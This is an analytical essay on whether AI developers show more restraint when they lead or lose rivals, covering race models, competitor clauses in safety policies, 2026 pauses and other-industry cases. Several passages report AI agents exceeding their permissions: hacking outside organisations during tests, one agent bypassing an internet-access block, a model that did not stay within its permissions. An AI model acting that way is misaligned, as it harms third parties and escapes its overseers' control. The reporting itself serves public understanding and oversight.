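They also report weak evidence that people who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, which is close to the claim that leaders use their lead to be more careful. The effect applies when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, a bigger lead didn't make them more careful, and the estimate goes slightly the other way.

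Comparing leaders and laggards here is also difficult because the leaders were partly selected for taking more risks. Everyone started level and only Unsafe choices gained extra ground, so a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. The researchers warn that their results don't show that one round's choice caused the next.

The experiment also couldn't show what happens when a rival disappears, because every participant had one until the end. A useful follow-up would remove some opponents halfway through, or freeze their progress, to test whether the remaining players switch to Safe.

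### Harm to other people

In all of these models, the developer that causes a disaster is harmed by it. A catastrophe ends the companies' profits or destroys the laboratories' future earnings, and in the experiment a player who took risks could lose only their own money. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to take care once it is far enough ahead to do so without losing the race.

When a government uses AI to break into another country's power grid, or a company uses it to manipulate customers, the victims bear most of the harm. The race models can't show whether losing a rival would make such behaviour more common, because nobody in them can use AI against anyone else.

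These models also leave out retaliation. In them, a rival can respond to the leader by going faster, but it can't sabotage a data centre, launch a missile or offer the leader's customers better treatment.

With no competitors to endanger, the lone laboratory in Gan's model considers the danger to itself but still ignores the danger to everyone else. The common rule has the same weakness, because it protects the laboratories' profits and doesn't count losses to the public. Gan says the rule isn't the best outcome for society.

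Enmity is the closest thing in Armstrong's model to a fear of what the winner might do. A team could think losing was nearly as bad as a disaster because it expected the winner to mistreat it. The model ends when a team wins, so it doesn't cover whether the winner would actually do so.

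## What AI developers have done when ahead and when pressed

No AI company has yet gained a permanent lead over its competitors, but several have led for months or years before another caught up. Their releases and promises before and after losing the lead are the closest thing to a real-world test of the three views. The test is rough, because companies choose what to reveal about unfinished models, and laws, managers and public opinion changed over the same years.

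### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models. In 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation, but let the public try only a restricted version. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thinks Google should have had a head start of several years.

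OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff at a meeting two weeks later that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so the company was moving more cautiously. Less than two months after the meeting, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which it opened to the public in March 2023. According to Bloomberg, employees who tested Bard had warned that it made things up and gave dangerous advice on subjects such as scuba diving, and one had asked the company not to launch it.

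Google had much the same managers and faced the same laws throughout those months. The main change was that a competitor arrived, and Google's caution ended soon afterwards. This is good evidence that a rival can reduce restraint, but weaker evidence that Google had been using its lead for safety. Google earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and a chatbot that gave people direct answers threatened that business. Arrow's replacement effect predicts that such a company will be slow to sell an invention until another company is about to.

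Anthropic had no such business to protect, but it also held back until a competitor had moved. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research and didn't launch Claude until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI, and that it released Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. This reasoning makes sense even for a company that puts safety first, because releasing Claude in 2022 might have started a race, while releasing it in 2023 added much less to one already under way.

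### Google's promise about weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, the senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was "a global competition" for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

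When Google made the promise, it was arguably the strongest AI company in the world. When it dropped the promise in 2025, it was one of several companies near the front, and DeepSeek's new model had shaken American markets about a week earlier. This timing is consistent with competition eroding restraint, but a change inside the company could also explain it. Google already had competitors for military contracts in 2018, yet its employees were influential enough to make it give up Maven, even though others could take over the work. In 2024 it fired dozens of employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

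OpenAI had removed its own blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. The Pentagon was becoming a bigger customer for AI, which could have led both companies to the same decision even if neither had feared falling behind.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

The leading developers have published policies that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply if they find them. Several contain a competitor clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do.

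Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has really changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

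Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, has a broader clause and fewer conditions. The company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether" other relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind reasons that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. For example, protecting one company's model from theft achieves less if spies can steal an equally capable model from another company.

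Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. A later version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the commitment to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which the company will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

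The OpenAI clause applies when a rival is careless, whereas the new Anthropic wording depends on how close the rival is. Anthropic's commitment to delay would end if any competitor caught up, even one with excellent safeguards. The wording also leaves the judgement to Anthropic and doesn't give a number of months, so an executive who always feels that rivals are close behind would never have to delay.

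All three companies wrote these clauses assuming that competition limits how careful they can be. If every competitor vanished, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could no longer use their exceptions, and Anthropic's commitment would apply in full. But the companies could still rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that these companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

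### Why matching a rival can add risk

Competitor clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model seems to make little difference. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains why this can go wrong. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.)

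Before removing its safeguards to match a rival, a company must know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Both are hard to judge from outside. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it may give criminals the first unprotected model that is good enough for their purpose.

Even a correct judgement can lead to more harm, because accidents tend to increase with the number of users. GovAI mentions bad health advice and chatbots that assist suicide. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and their models seriously harm one user in a million each year with safeguards and five in a million without. With safeguards, they harm 200 people a year between them. If one company drops its safeguards, the total rises to 600. If the second company then does the same, it harms 400 more people a year, bringing the total to 1,000, even though it has only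 matched a standard already in use elsewhere.

GovAI also worries that when several companies have such clauses, one company lowering its safeguards could cause the others to lower theirs all at once. Or standards could slip so gradually that nobody notices how much the risk has grown. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this process, but OpenAI could keep that promise and still end up with weak safeguards if its rival's kept getting weaker.

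### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic soon had a significant lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which Amodei says the company first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it rewrote its policy. Until June, only its cyber-defence partners had access to them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, but says it needed the time to develop stronger safeguards against hacking.

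On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web, it came first on all the main benchmarks, and for a short time no other company had a public model as good. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by blocking those requests and still stayed ahead. This is the best example so far of a developer using a lead for safety, as Amodei says careful companies will.

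Anthropic restrained its releases more than its development. A few days before launching Fable 5, it published a paper in which it called for leading laboratories to slow down together but didn't commit to pausing alone.

The restricted release also had limits as a safeguard. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, points out that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay gave defenders some months to repair their systems, but it couldn't keep the capability from others for long.

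### Pauses after the summer's incidents

The next acts of restraint followed a series of accidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during a test in May.

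OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Kahn (2026) reported on August 18. Anthropic also paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers similar tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Axios adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

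A longer interruption at OpenAI began in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to September 20, when an agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says the September pause hurt the company's competitive position and that the company acted without knowing what standards its rivals were following.

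News broke on September 28 that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. According to Reuters, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI already had an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, on the market, so it still had a leading product after the decision.

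Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was far ahead at this point. Amodei later said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If competition reliably forced companies to match each other's haste, either should have kept going while the other made repairs.

The companies may still have paused more out of self-interest than caution. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, and it may have to stop to find out what went wrong. Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations that were circulating in August. The companies might have wanted to cut their spending before listing on the stock market, run out of computing power, or hoped for rules that would keep newcomers out. He takes seriously the simpler possibility that they feared losing control of their models.

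### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

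The accord came too late to explain the pauses. OpenAI's first pause was public by August 18 and Anthropic's by September 1, and OpenAI's second began days before the signing. The accord might make later restraint easier, because if all the signatories pay for auditors and act on what they find, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. But it carries no legal penalty for companies that break it, and it does not limit how fast they can build stronger models.

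### Anthropic's steps in November

Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on November 30, was different because it postponed the development of a stronger model and didn't follow an accident. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no specific security incident or concern had prompted the company to move pretraining from November to January. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then.

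Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make the weights of its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei also described delays to finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, weren't yet good enough. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

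Another measure targets AI that speeds up its own development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

Six weeks is a substantial delay if the nearest American rival is only a few months behind, but it is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with no progress for six weeks would still produce as much progress as about 21 months at the old speed. Progress wouldn't stop completely, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits to train the next one.

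Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, because Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when to start. In October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares, and warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so the author believes the company did postpone something. But he notes that it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its stock market debut on November 19.

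Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators from METR and other organisations, partly so that people don't have to take its word. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic's original promise to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI matched the promise, but thezvi says neither company has fully kept it. One reason is that they have intellectual property to protect. Competition therefore makes restraint harder to verify, even when a company is willing to show it.

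### What explains the timing

Being ahead helps explain why Google and Anthropic held back their first chatbots, and why Anthropic could hold back Mythos for four months. It doesn't explain why the leading companies slowed down in August and September 2026, when they were close together.

Accidents best explain what the developers did in those months. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face and again after new failures in September, and Anthropic moved its engineers after discovering its own break-ins. But Anthropic held Mythos back before any of these events, and Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay. Accidents may still have influenced that delay by making him more worried about the next model.

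Existing laws explain little, since California's SB 53 didn't require anyone to stop training. But companies might have been trying to influence future laws. Siegler notes that in August the White House was already planning to vet leading models before their release. Johnson points out that Amodei's November essay came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI, and that House Democrats had promised to make regulation a priority. Amodei presented Anthropic's new measures as first steps towards the law he wanted Congress to pass, so the prospect of regulation probably helps to explain why he announced them when he did.

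Public pressure grew quickly in September, after the first pauses. Martin attributes the change in opinion to the Hugging Face attack, a report from Anthropic about users whose research could have helped them build biological weapons, and warnings from scientists that had gradually built up. The public was therefore reacting to some of the same events as the companies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of public pressure on the companies from the effect of the events themselves.

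Investors have reacted to slowdowns in different ways. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's stock market listing. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay. Tech Trenches cautions that Anthropic was joining major share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise at least suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

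People who blame rivalry for haste can reply that the companies slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. This is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two evenly matched companies can both hold back once the danger seems high enough, and the summer's accidents could have convinced both at once that it was. This is a reasonable explanation for August, but it fits OpenAI's September pause less well if the company really didn't know what its rivals were doing.

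The pauses were also short. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, about two months after it shelved version 6.1, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company might accept a delay of a few weeks in a close race and still refuse the year or two of extra alignment work that Amodei has talked about.

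Amodei's November proposals suggest how much competition still matters. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next, but according to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. He may want to test the idea before extending it. But if he thinks 60 days is the right length, Anthropic is waiting less than a quarter of that time while its rivals don't have to wait at all.

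## What companies in other industries did when rivals came or went

Every leading AI developer still has close rivals, so nobody can observe what one does after losing them all, but other industries offer some examples. Facebook outlasted the social networks it first competed with, and by 2020 Google handled nearly nine in ten American web searches. In Chile, by contrast, the government has brought competitors into places where a single company used to inspect every car.

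### Facebook's promise about privacy

When Facebook started in 2004, MySpace was a bigger social network and was also free, so Facebook couldn't compete by charging less and offered more privacy instead. *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) describes how anyone could see a MySpace profile by default, while Facebook showed profiles only to friends and classmates. Facebook also promised that it would not use cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser, "to collect private information from any user".

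In November 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which tracked what people did on other websites, such as which film they rented from Blockbuster, and showed it to their friends. A petition against Beacon gathered 50,000 signatures within days, users sued, and the retailer Overstock withdrew. At the time, MySpace still had about twice as many users as Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg apologised within a month and let people opt out, and Facebook later closed Beacon. In 2009 Facebook promised to let users vote on future changes to its privacy policy.

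Facebook abolished the votes in 2012, when it had more than a billion users. In the last vote, 88% of voters opposed the company's proposals, but the result would have been binding only if 30% of all users, about 300 million people, had voted. Only 589,000 did. In June 2014 Facebook announced that it would target advertisements using people's activity on other websites, which it could see because millions of sites had installed its Like buttons. By then most of its early competitors had closed or faded. Srinivasan argues that people accepted in 2014 what they had rejected in 2007 because they had no alternative. In a 2018 survey, users were less satisfied with Facebook than with almost any American airline, yet its user numbers kept growing.

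Zuckerberg ran the company throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the reversal. But Facebook had gone public in 2012, and its new investors wanted it to earn more from advertising. The date when it lost its rivals is also imprecise. Google announced the closure of its social network Orkut 18 days after Facebook's change, and kept a newer one, Google+, open until 2019.

Competition had also restrained Facebook less than its promises suggested. In 2007 a Facebook executive told the New York Times that the company received no data about purchases that users declined to share. Within hours, a security researcher showed that it did receive such data. In 2010 another researcher found that the Like button could track even people without Facebook accounts. The company called this a bug. Users could punish Facebook only for practices they knew about, and they usually relied on outside researchers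 to uncover them.

In November 2025, US judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in a case about its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that the Federal Trade Commission hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly, partly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling leaves open whether Facebook had a monopoly in 2014. It also suggests that a company can lose its rivals and later face new ones. But the new rivals didn't lead Facebook to restore its old promise, and TikTok collects a lot of data about its users.

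### Google's freedom to make search worse

In August 2024 another judge in the same court, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Google did this through exclusive distribution agreements, under which it paid companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default.

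The ruling cites a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could significantly reduce the quality of its search results without losing search revenue. Mehta treated this freedom as evidence of monopoly power. He didn't find that Google had used it to make search worse, and he described Google's search engine as the best in the industry. Competitors therefore weren't forcing Google to keep its standards up, but something else apparently was, perhaps the engineers' pride in their work or fear of a competitor that didn't exist yet.

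Advertisers, who pay for the service, did get a worse deal. In *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides from the case, Israel quotes Mehta's finding that Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their advertisements. Google also stopped letting them opt out of having their advertisements matched to searches beyond the words they had chosen. Over the same period, Google raised its advertising prices well above what Mehta thought a competitive market would allow.

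In September 2025, as a remedy, Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and AI products, but refused to make Google sell Chrome or the Android operating system, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, quotes his main reason: "GenAI changed the course of this case." Chatbots were now competing with search. Google's critics thought he had let a monopolist off lightly. If Mehta was right about chatbots, a company that looked unassailable in 2020 faced a serious challenge a few years later from a product that wasn't a search engine.

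### Garages that compete for drivers

Competition can also weaken a safeguard. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much, and the state sets the price of the test. Passing a car that should fail is illegal, but it pleases the customer, who may come back for repairs. The people who breathe the fumes have no say in which garage the driver chooses.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often. Garages might cluster where people own cleaner cars, but competition had a bigger effect on the results of cars built before 1996. Mechanics can cheat more easily on these cars because the test measures their exhaust, whereas newer cars have a computer that records faults. The bigger effect on older cars therefore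 fits cheating better than a difference in the cars.

Other findings support this. Garages with more competitors were more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. Newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, report that in New York, one more competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised the pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points or less, from about 93%. They suspect that New York already had so many garages that another one made little difference, and that most of the damage happens when a monopolist gets its first competitor.

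Barahona and his colleagues could test this in Chile because about half of its local vehicle inspection markets have only one company. The government decides how many companies can operate in each market, and between 2013 and 2024 it added competitors in 13 of them. Using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, the researchers compared the same vehicles and companies before and after a competitor arrived.

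A new competitor made vehicles nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass their whole inspection at an existing company. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so the failure rate fell by about half. The effect was largest where there had been a monopoly. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because the existing company wanted drivers to know that it was lenient. Nearby air pollution rose by about 20%.

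Two inspection companies share a pool of drivers, so both would do better if both were honest and neither risked losing its licence. But each can win drivers from the other by being lenient, and in practice both are lenient. People who blame rivalry see the same collective action problem in AI. In Chile, having no competitor made inspection companies more careful.

These monopolists still answered to the government, which could take away their licences. Barahona and his colleagues recommend that companies bid for the right to be the only inspector in an area, but they don't suggest leaving the winner unsupervised. A monopolist that feared no regulator wouldn't need to cheat to win customers from competitors, but it would also have little to lose by skimping on its tests.

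### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A company that sells bonds usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. The company wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business in the United States until the late 1990s, when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow quickly.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries in which Fitch won a lot of business with those in which it won less. Where Fitch had grown more, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. As Bennett and colleagues point out, the agencies weren't breaking the law, but investors were getting worse information.

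This evidence is weaker than the Chilean study's. Fitch didn't enter industries at random, and it may have grown fastest in those where companies deserved higher ratings anyway. In 2015 Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang accounted for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn's result is in the direction one would expect when borrowers choose the agency, but the size of the effect is uncertain and might be zero.

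### What the people who can leave want

Facebook became less restrained as its competitors faded, whereas Chilean vehicle inspectors became less restrained when competitors arrived. This is probably because their customers wanted different things. Competition led Facebook to protect privacy because its users wanted it, but weakened vehicle inspections because drivers wanted to pass.

A company gives the most weight to the wishes of the people it is afraid of losing, even if they pay nothing. Facebook's paying customers were advertisers, and tracking made their advertisements more effective. Users paid nothing, but without them Facebook had no audience to sell, so it had to respect their wishes as long as they could switch to a rival.

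In Chile, a new competitor also raised pass rates for safety tests by about 5 percentage points, even though drivers have good reason to want faulty brakes found. Barahona and his colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers might still learn about faults when their cars pass, and then repair them later or drive more carefully. If so, drivers wanted the information without the penalty, which would show that customers can want to avoid a restraint that is good for them.

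AI companies exercise several kinds of restraint, and customers don't feel the same way about all of them.

| What an AI company might do | Who benefits most | What customers probably want | Likely effect of losing rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep conversations private | Customers | More privacy | Less restraint |
| Reduce false answers | Customers | More reliability | Less restraint |
| Refuse to help people make weapons | The public | Fewer mistaken refusals | More restraint |
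| Delay a model that might attack other people's systems | The public | An earlier release | More restraint |

The last column is a guess based on these older industries. Its predictions of more restraint depend on the company having some other reason to be careful, such as a law, a conscience or the risk of a lawsuit.

### When strangers bear the harm

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release of an AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. Unlike the race models described earlier, theirs includes harm to the public, only part of which the company bears. They begin with a monopolist and find that its incentives match society's only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits.

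Suppose a safe model would earn a company 20 and be worth another 40 to its customers, while an unsafe one would cause 100 of harm. The company gets a third of the benefits, so it would make the right decision if the law made it pay for a third of the harm. If it expected to pay for only a tenth, it might release a model that society would want it to keep testing, even if it had no competitors.

When two companies compete, they can end up in a race to the bottom if the first to release gains a lasting advantage. This is more likely when their models are similar, because similar models tend to be safe or unsafe together. A company that expects its own model to be safe will then expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more to gain by releasing first. But competition can also cause delay. If tests before release aren't very informative, each company may wait for the other to release first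 and find out whether the technology is dangerous.

Choi and his colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model once it has done harm, and that this prevents further harm. A garage's licence and a credit rating can also be withdrawn. But an AI agent that had copied itself onto other people's computers might be impossible to withdraw, so a company couldn't safely learn from the failure of its own model or anyone else's.

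The older cases also concern what companies sold and how they treated people, and none involved deciding how fast to invent something more powerful. So we can learn from them about an AI company's releases and treatment of customers, but very little about whether it would slow its research after losing a rival.

Even for releases, it may be harder to predict what an AI company's customers want than what drivers want. A bank that uses an AI agent wants it to be reliable, and would probably be sued if the agent broke into another company's network. The bank's interests therefore overlap with the public's, at least for harms that can be traced to the bank. They overlap much less when a stranger uses the same model to design a virus, because the bank loses nothing as a customer and may never learn which model the stranger used.

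Governments are unusual customers because they also write the rules. Chile could threaten to replace its inspectors because other companies could test cars. A government that relied on the only company with advanced AI would find it much harder to make such a threat.

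## How large a lead governments want before limiting AI

American officials often say that the United States is comfortably ahead of China in AI and that it must not lose. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China is "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both claims can be true, since a leader can be overtaken. But if a lead makes a government more willing to limit AI, American policy should show some sign of that by now, unless the lead is still too small.

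### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models have taken an average of about seven months to match the scores of American models, according to ChinaTalk's analysis of a possible American slowdown. This figure is based on measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into one index.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar figure in May 2026, when it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. The center isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. But some of its test questions aren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

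Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, makes the race look much closer. Its 2026 edition put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The leading models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and a model with that advantage wins about 56% of the votes. The percentage itself means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any model getting better or worse.

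Arena's voters also mostly ask everyday questions, which good models from both countries can answer. Two models can be nearly equal at answering these but differ widely in how well they find software flaws or work alone on a program for a day. Epoch's estimate and the centre's are therefore more useful to a government worried about cyberattacks or automated AI research.

Even Epoch's figure may be too low, because it dates each model from its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this, making the lead roughly nine months, but its headline figure of six to seven months leaves the adjustment out.

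None of these estimates puts China ahead, and none gives the United States a full year.

### What a slowdown would cost

How much of this lead the United States could safely give up depends on why China is so close behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to explain the gap by comparing computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, even counting the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, the think tank expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months through distillation.

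The ChinaTalk analysis estimates that Chinese companies gain slightly more than this from following the Americans, because they also learn in other ways. For example, a company can wait a few months and buy training material for a fraction of what the first customers paid. The analysis therefore estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American work.

Each further improvement in AI takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a lot of computing power slows progress less than one might expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies permanently gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, and the lead it produces would fall from 13 months to just under ten. The United States would be about five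 months ahead if Chinese companies still won back half of that lead, or about three months ahead if they still won back six and a half months.

On these figures, a drastic cut would shrink the lead but not end it. However, the calculation assumes that the old relationship between computing power and progress still holds, although AI now does much of the work of building AI. The estimate for distillation also rests on little evidence, mostly experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

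American companies could instead keep building at full speed but test each finished model for another six months before releasing it. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk's author expects the real gap to stay about the same, or even widen. But Epoch counts from release, so its measured gap of seven months would at first shrink to about one. The policy could therefore look like a disaster, and politicians might drop it even if China were as far behind as before.

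The lead could also grow without American developers working faster, if Chinese developers could copy less from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If such defences held, the lead might grow towards the 13-month gap, but Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Chinese developers can also learn a lot about programming from what a model does on a customer's computer, such as which files it edits, and hiding the model's reasoning doesn't hide that.

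### A lead that nobody can name

Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, that tighter chip controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policies that the real answer is "the larger, the better". Without a specific target, it is hard to check whether the United States is close to a large enough lead.

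Conversations on one trip are weak evidence, but public statements are consistent with them. Bessent and President Trump both want to keep the lead, and neither has said how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic has mentioned 12 to 24 months, but as a lead the United States could gain by acting quickly. It didn't say it would be content to slow down once the country had that lead.

Governments can specify how large a lead they want. From 1889, Britain aimed for a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. It could therefore estimate how many battleships it needed, though that number rose when either of the other two countries built more.

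Qian thinks Washington has no figure for how large a lead is enough because it isn't really reacting to the measured gap. Chinese models have trailed on benchmarks all year, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She traces this to six beliefs about China's other strengths. Three concern what goes into AI (researchers, electricity and data), and three concern how well China sells its AI and spreads its use.

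Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, which is evidence against the belief that China's best researchers are going home. People who hold this belief also think China has more engineers. Some prominent people have returned, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot. But people of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, and Chinese companies find it hard to lure people back because they pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments.

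Researchers who had settled in America by 2019 may be less likely to leave than this year's graduates, so the figures might not reflect a recent change. Qian also points out that DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. She means this as a sign of weakness, but it could equally suggest that a few hundred good people are enough to stay within months of the frontier.

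People worry about electricity because China generates about twice as much as the United States, and AI needs a lot. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, though, and Qian adds that China has less electricity per person. The figure per person isn't very relevant, because a data centre needs spare power in one place, whatever the national average. Her better argument is that electricity can't replace chips. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for the advanced chips and memory that China lacks, so an American slowdown wouldn't let China use its larger electricity supply to build better models.

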